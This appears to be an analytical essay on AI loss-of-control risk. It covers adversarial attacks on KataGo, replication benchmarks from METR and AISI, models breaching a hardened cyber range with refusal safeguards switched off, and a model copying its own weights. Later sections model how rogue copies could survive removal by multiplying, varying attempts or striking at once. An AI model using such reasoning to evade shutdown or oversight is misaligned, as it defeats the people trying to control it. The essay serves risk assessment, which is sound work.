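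KataGo also couldn't learn from a defeat, because its weights stayed fixed and it kept no record of earlier games, so the same trick kept working. An agent can keep notes, and its developer can retrain it. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attacker is still looking for a weakness. Learning to resist a known attack also takes comparatively little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them.

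This helps only if someone notices what went wrong, and an agent that doesn't detect its own failure won't write a useful note about it. KataGo's estimates showed it winning until almost the last move. Similarly, the agent that received half a sales table confidently reported the wrong revenue.

Language-model agents differ from KataGo most in starting with broad knowledge from pre-training. KataGo has learned only from Go positions, and nobody can warn it about rings in words. An agent's pre-training data covers fraud, sabotage and security teams, and the agent can follow a warning in its instructions, so known tricks should be much easier to guard against. This doesn't make agents robust in general, since Tseng and colleagues point out that language models also fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them.

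Agents may also have more room to recover. A Go program that loses a large ring of stones usually loses the game, but an agent blocked by one shop can try another. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

### Obstacles that look for weaknesses

It helps to separate obstacles that become more common because the agent handles them badly from those that don't. Broken installers, expired logins and full disks are the second kind, because they occur for the same reasons whether or not the agent is good at fixing them. A gap in training on these obstacles hurts the agent only as often as they naturally occur, and adding the most common failures to training works well.

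A security team that studies the agent is much more like the adversary in Go. With a copy of the model, the team can try thousands of situations, find one that the agent misjudges and save it for when it matters. A trader who works out how an agent places its orders can do something similar, as can a fraudster who keeps changing an invoice until agents pay it. How an agent does in ordinary practice is a poor guide to how it will do against such people, because they choose the situations it faces.

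Many human obstacles fall in between. The colleague who keeps deleting the agent's files responds to what it does, but hasn't searched for its particular weaknesses. A shop's defences against bots usually target automated visitors in general. An agent that considers whether someone is interfering deliberately may get past both obstacles without having practised against either.

A defender also resembles the adversary more closely the longer the agent stays the same. Anyone can download KataGo and study it for months, as Shin could before the match. An agent whose developer keeps the model private and updates it often is harder to study, and a weakness found in one version may not exist in another. Wang and colleagues' attack on the finished KataGo worked poorly against a much earlier version.

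## How much novelty dangerous autonomy would involve

People trying to stop a rogue AI system might probe it for weaknesses as patiently as the researchers who beat KataGo. But the system would also have to pay for servers, install software and keep itself running, and agents already practise that kind of work. The reconstructed argument that training coverage leads to danger assumes that most of the obstacles such a system would meet are ordinary ones like these.

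### What an agent acting alone would need

In an early and influential METR paper, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a system's ability to make money, turn it into more computing power, install itself on new machines and improve itself there, and recognise when a strategy has failed and adopt another. Rogue replication is when copies of the system spread this way against human wishes.

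The definition doesn't require the system to escape from its developer, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone stole or leaked the model's weights. It therefore leaves out what may be the hardest obstacle, the developer's security.

In 2023, the team tested four agents, built on GPT-4 and Claude, on 12 tasks that it considered easier than replicating in the real world. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to setting up an AI model on a rented server. The agents completed 9 of 48 runs. They often made sensible plans but got stuck when something went wrong. One agent ended more than half of its failed tasks in a repetitive loop. A missing library could be enough to stop an agent, because agents blamed their login details for errors caused by bugs or missing software.

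Other accounts focus more on how a system would stay in operation. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a system that earns the money to run itself and moves between computers, so that no single company can easily shut it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a benchmark, RepliBench, to test the skills needed for self-replication. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did well at obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto new computers and to keep their access.

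This order is odd if coverage determines the results, because installing software on a server is closer to what agents practise than earning a living is. The tests may explain the order, since AISI ran them in controlled, simplified environments, where money is easier to obtain because no real customer has to pay. AISI also cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself. At the time, it thought success in real-world conditions was unlikely, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

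### What "adaptation" means in these accounts

METR's list requires very little adaptation. An agent that notices a failure and tries something else has carried out two steps of the troubleshooting routine. It could meet this requirement by trying one hosting company after another until one accepted it. But Kinniment and colleagues also write of adapting to "novel challenges", which is closer to working out a response that training didn't supply. A system might be capable of the first kind of adaptation but not the second.

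*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, describes how a population of copies could adapt even if no single copy learns anything. Copies that are better at avoiding detection or earning money would survive and multiply, while the others would die out. This requires the copies to differ. Copies of the same weights start out almost identical, but they might come to differ through their notes, the software around them or further training.

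Kinniment and colleagues expect that copies could pay for such training themselves. A system that kept failing at an obstacle might build a practice environment for it, as ACuRL does for office programs. This would help far more with learning unfamiliar software than with dealing with a fraud investigator.

Whether investigators count as an obstacle depends on the definition of dangerous autonomy. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes Anthropic's interpretation of METR's idea, in which the test is whether a model can gather resources, deceive people and survive "in the absence of human intervention to stop the model". Under that definition, most of the remaining obstacles are ordinary because nobody is trying to stop the model. A developer could then find that a model had crossed the threshold without learning whether it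 would survive for long once people noticed it.

### Sorting the work by novelty

The table groups the main activities by whether their obstacles already appear in training, are new instances of known types, or are new types. The grouping is a rough judgement based on published training environments.

| Activity | Mostly repeats and new instances | Possible new types |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money | Software jobs, vague instructions, payment forms | A client or bank that becomes suspicious |
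| Obtaining computing power | Sign-up pages, quotas, billing errors | A hosting company that investigates its customer |
| Installing copies | Missing libraries, too little memory, unfamiliar hardware | Few |
| Keeping copies running | Expired logins, full disks, software updates | Several companies cooperating to remove the copies |
| Getting into protected systems | Known kinds of weakness in unfamiliar software | A security team that changes its defences in response |

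Nearly everything in the last column comes from people. An agent would have read about such people in pre-training, but without practising against them.

Some obstacles that models haven't practised overcoming also come very early. In METR's 2023 tests, agents often failed to create accounts with services such as email providers. Kinniment and colleagues therefore supplied accounts for most of the tasks, because otherwise this one obstacle would have decided the results of many of them. Outside a test, a system would not get this help, although someone who had stolen the model might provide it.

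The mixture of obstacles would also depend on what the system was trying to do. A few copies that paid for their servers with freelance programming might attract no attention and so meet mostly ordinary obstacles, but they could do little damage. An operation with thousands of copies could do far more, and would give banks, hosting companies and governments more reason to look for it. The share of obstacles that people create on purpose would probably grow with the harm the system could cause.

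### A hardened network

The best recent evidence is about breaking into protected systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, which is a simulated company network for testing attackers. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the help of an outside security company.

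The models' goal was to gain administrator control over the network's research section, and they received no guidance on how to do it. The table combines figures from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
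| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve only about 5% of the time, so the true rate under these conditions is probably higher.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections, which didn't work well inside the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, a step AISI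 had meant to require.

The setup error removed one stage of the attack. The absence of defenders matters more here, because the typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15 hours without anyone reacting to it. After a wrong guess, the model could try again on a network that had not changed except through the model's own actions.

Other differences from a real network could make the test harder or easier than real attacks. Zero Energy had no careless employees, none of the forgotten old software that real companies accumulate, and no cloud services, which most companies now rely on. The goal was also narrow. AISI thinks the models could have done better with better software around them, bigger budgets, or a person steering them.

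### Original research or a trained skill

According to AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and combined what they learned about different systems. They built tools they lacked and repaired tools that broke. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges.

This can reasonably be called adaptation. AISI had planted no route for the models to find, so each model had to work one out within a single attempt. The median run also used 73 million tokens, and an agent that could only repeat remembered attacks would presumably have run out of them long before that.

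Hacking may be a trained skill, because security work is easy to practise. A program can check whether an attack succeeded, and a company can reset a simulated network as often as it likes. Xiaomi already trains its agents on confirmed software bugs, and OpenAI may do something similar on a larger scale. Zero Energy runs Windows, which has many thousands of pages of public documentation. An agent can also learn the routine of forming and testing hypotheses from other networks.

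The method was probably familiar to the models, but the way through this particular network was not. Zero Energy was a very hard new instance of a known type, if the test is whether a learned response still works once the details change. The skill is no less dangerous for having been trained, because it includes finding weaknesses that the network's builders hadn't noticed.

Results on other security tests suggest that models still do worse when the details are unfamiliar. In OpenAI's testing, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software weaknesses, but 39% on a version built from weaknesses found in the previous three months. The newer weaknesses are less likely to have appeared in training, but they may also be harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of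 a separate set of 226 challenges that use real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in a short time, but the model still failed to solve more than half of the challenges.

OpenAI treats novelty as part of the danger. Its safety framework defines a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many hardened real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out "novel strategies" against hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold.

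AISI could distinguish adaptation from trained skill more clearly by changing Zero Energy during a run. If defenders closed the route a model was using and replaced it with a convincing decoy, a model that only followed its usual method would probably waste hours on the decoy, while one that adapted should begin to act as if defenders might be responding to it.

### Attacks that people direct

Real attacks have so far needed much less ingenuity. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software that lets AI agents carry out attacks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing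 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

Earlier that month the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had described the danger similarly in a speech previewed in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). He attributed the risk to old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on an enormous scale, not to new methods invented by AI.

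These attacks are good evidence that an attacker can do serious harm without encountering or creating anything new. An attacker who is free to choose victims can pick those with familiar weaknesses. A rogue system looking for computing power would have the same freedom. In Go, by contrast, the adversary chose the positions and KataGo had to play them.

They are much weaker evidence about autonomy, because people were directing them. Those people chose the targets, obtained the models and set up the software, and they could presumably step in when an agent got stuck. They also bore the legal risk and handled any money. An agent on its own would have to do all of this, including the parts that involve banks and identity checks. The NCSC can also count only the attacks that someone noticed, and unusual attacks may be less likely to be noticed.

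### When people respond

The opposing case is that breaking in once is very different from operating for months while people try to stop it. A rogue system couldn't avoid its pursuers by choosing easier targets, because they would decide how to act against it. They could freeze an account, change a login procedure or offer the system a job as a trap. Since risks compound over a long task, one response that the system couldn't handle might end the operation.

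*International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) concluded that agents couldn't yet operate alone for as long as loss of control would require. They failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. Systems had shown an ability to persist only in certain laboratory settings. In one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server when it had the chance.

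The part of this judgement about long tasks has quickly become outdated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites an estimate that autonomous replication would require the ability to complete tasks lasting weeks. The best models' time horizon has already reached about one week. If "weeks" means a working month of 160 hours, and horizons keep doubling at the recent rate, models would reach that level in mid-2027. But METR's tasks don't include anyone who wants the agent to fail, so an agent could reach that level and still be helpless against a determined investigator.

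A test with human attackers on real organisations gives some idea of how an attack changes when defenders respond. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had a red team (a group that attacks an organisation with its consent) use the same methods on two operators of critical infrastructure at once. At one, staff caught the first intrusion and cut off the affected machines within 2 to 20 minutes, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). At the other, nobody responded, and the red team read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed.

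The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that the red team nonetheless gained control of the central Windows network at both organisations. So a quick response doesn't guarantee a successful defence, and some important organisations hardly respond. However, a red team can try again the next day, while a rogue agent that lost its server within two minutes might have nowhere left to try from.

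Nobody has published a test that combines all of this, with an agent that has to support itself for months against people trying to shut it down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judged in August that current abilities were insufficient for loss of control, and said the growing evidence was about separate abilities. In October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found only weak evidence that current models have the abilities that would lead to loss of control. But it attributed this to immature evaluation methods and warned against taking it as a sign of low risk.

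### A hundred attempts

The usual reply to the opposing case is that a rogue system wouldn't depend on a single copy. Suppose an operation has only a 2% chance of success. If 100 copies try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{100}\approx 87\%$$

Cost wouldn't prevent this. A hundred runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy come to about $17,000. For some purposes one success would be enough, since a copy that obtained a lot of computing power could start many more copies.

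But copies of one model aren't independent. They share weights and training, so an obstacle missing from training is new to all of them. Every copy of KataGo deployed in 2022 had the same trouble with rings of stones, and a hundred copies facing an opponent who exploited it would have lost most of their games.

To see the effect, let $P$ be the success rate of each attempt, given whatever the copies have in common, such as a blind spot or the quality of the defenders. The chance of at least one success is then

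$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-P)^{100}\big]$$

If $P$ averages 2% but varies between situations, the chance of at least one success is always below 87%. The extra successes in favourable situations add little to this chance, because one success is enough. $P$ averages 2% in every row of the table.

| How often a shared blind spot defeats every copy | Success rate per attempt otherwise | Chance of at least one success in 100 |
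|---|---|---|
| Never | 2% | 87% |
| Half of the time | 4% | 49% |
| 9 times in 10 | 20% | 10% |
| 24 times in 25 | 50% | 4% |

AISI's ranges include both failures where luck mattered and failures that suggest a missing ability. On an easier simulated network, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Luck clearly mattered in those results, and at a rate of 3 in 10, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. On Zero Energy, the Astra models always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. There were too few attempts to rule out that Sol would eventually have succeeded, but the pattern looks more like a missing ability than bad luck. GPT-5's record on METR's tasks also suggests missing abilities, since it always solved some tasks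 and always failed others.

A rogue system could vary its attempts by choosing different targets, giving each copy different instructions or using several different models. If a blind spot concerns only one brand of software, trying a hundred different targets raises its odds of success again, but if the system can't recognise when somebody is setting a trap, changing targets helps only until it meets another one.

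Failed attempts can also warn the defenders. Suppose the copies try one after another, each with a 2% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of leading people to a fix that stops all later attempts. The chance that a copy succeeds before this happens is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.98\times0.05}\approx 29\%$$

and making more than 100 attempts hardly raises it. The copies could all try at the same moment, before anyone had time to react, but a hundred simultaneous attacks are harder to miss than one.

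Over a longer period, survival depends on whether copies multiply faster than people remove them. Suppose people have a 5% chance each week of shutting down any given copy. A single copy has a 7% chance of lasting a year. But if each copy also has a 6% chance each week of setting up another, the population grows by 1% a week on average. A group that starts from one copy still dies out five times in six. If 20 copies each start a group, and the groups survive or die out independently, the chance that all 20 die out is less than 3%.

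If a modest improvement in the defence raises the weekly risk from 5% to 7%, the population shrinks instead and is certain to die out eventually. The decline is slow, with about 12 of the 20 copies left after a year on average. Shared weaknesses could make it much faster. If hosting companies learned to recognise one copy by how it filled in forms or paid its bills, they could use the same method to find the rest and remove most of them within days.
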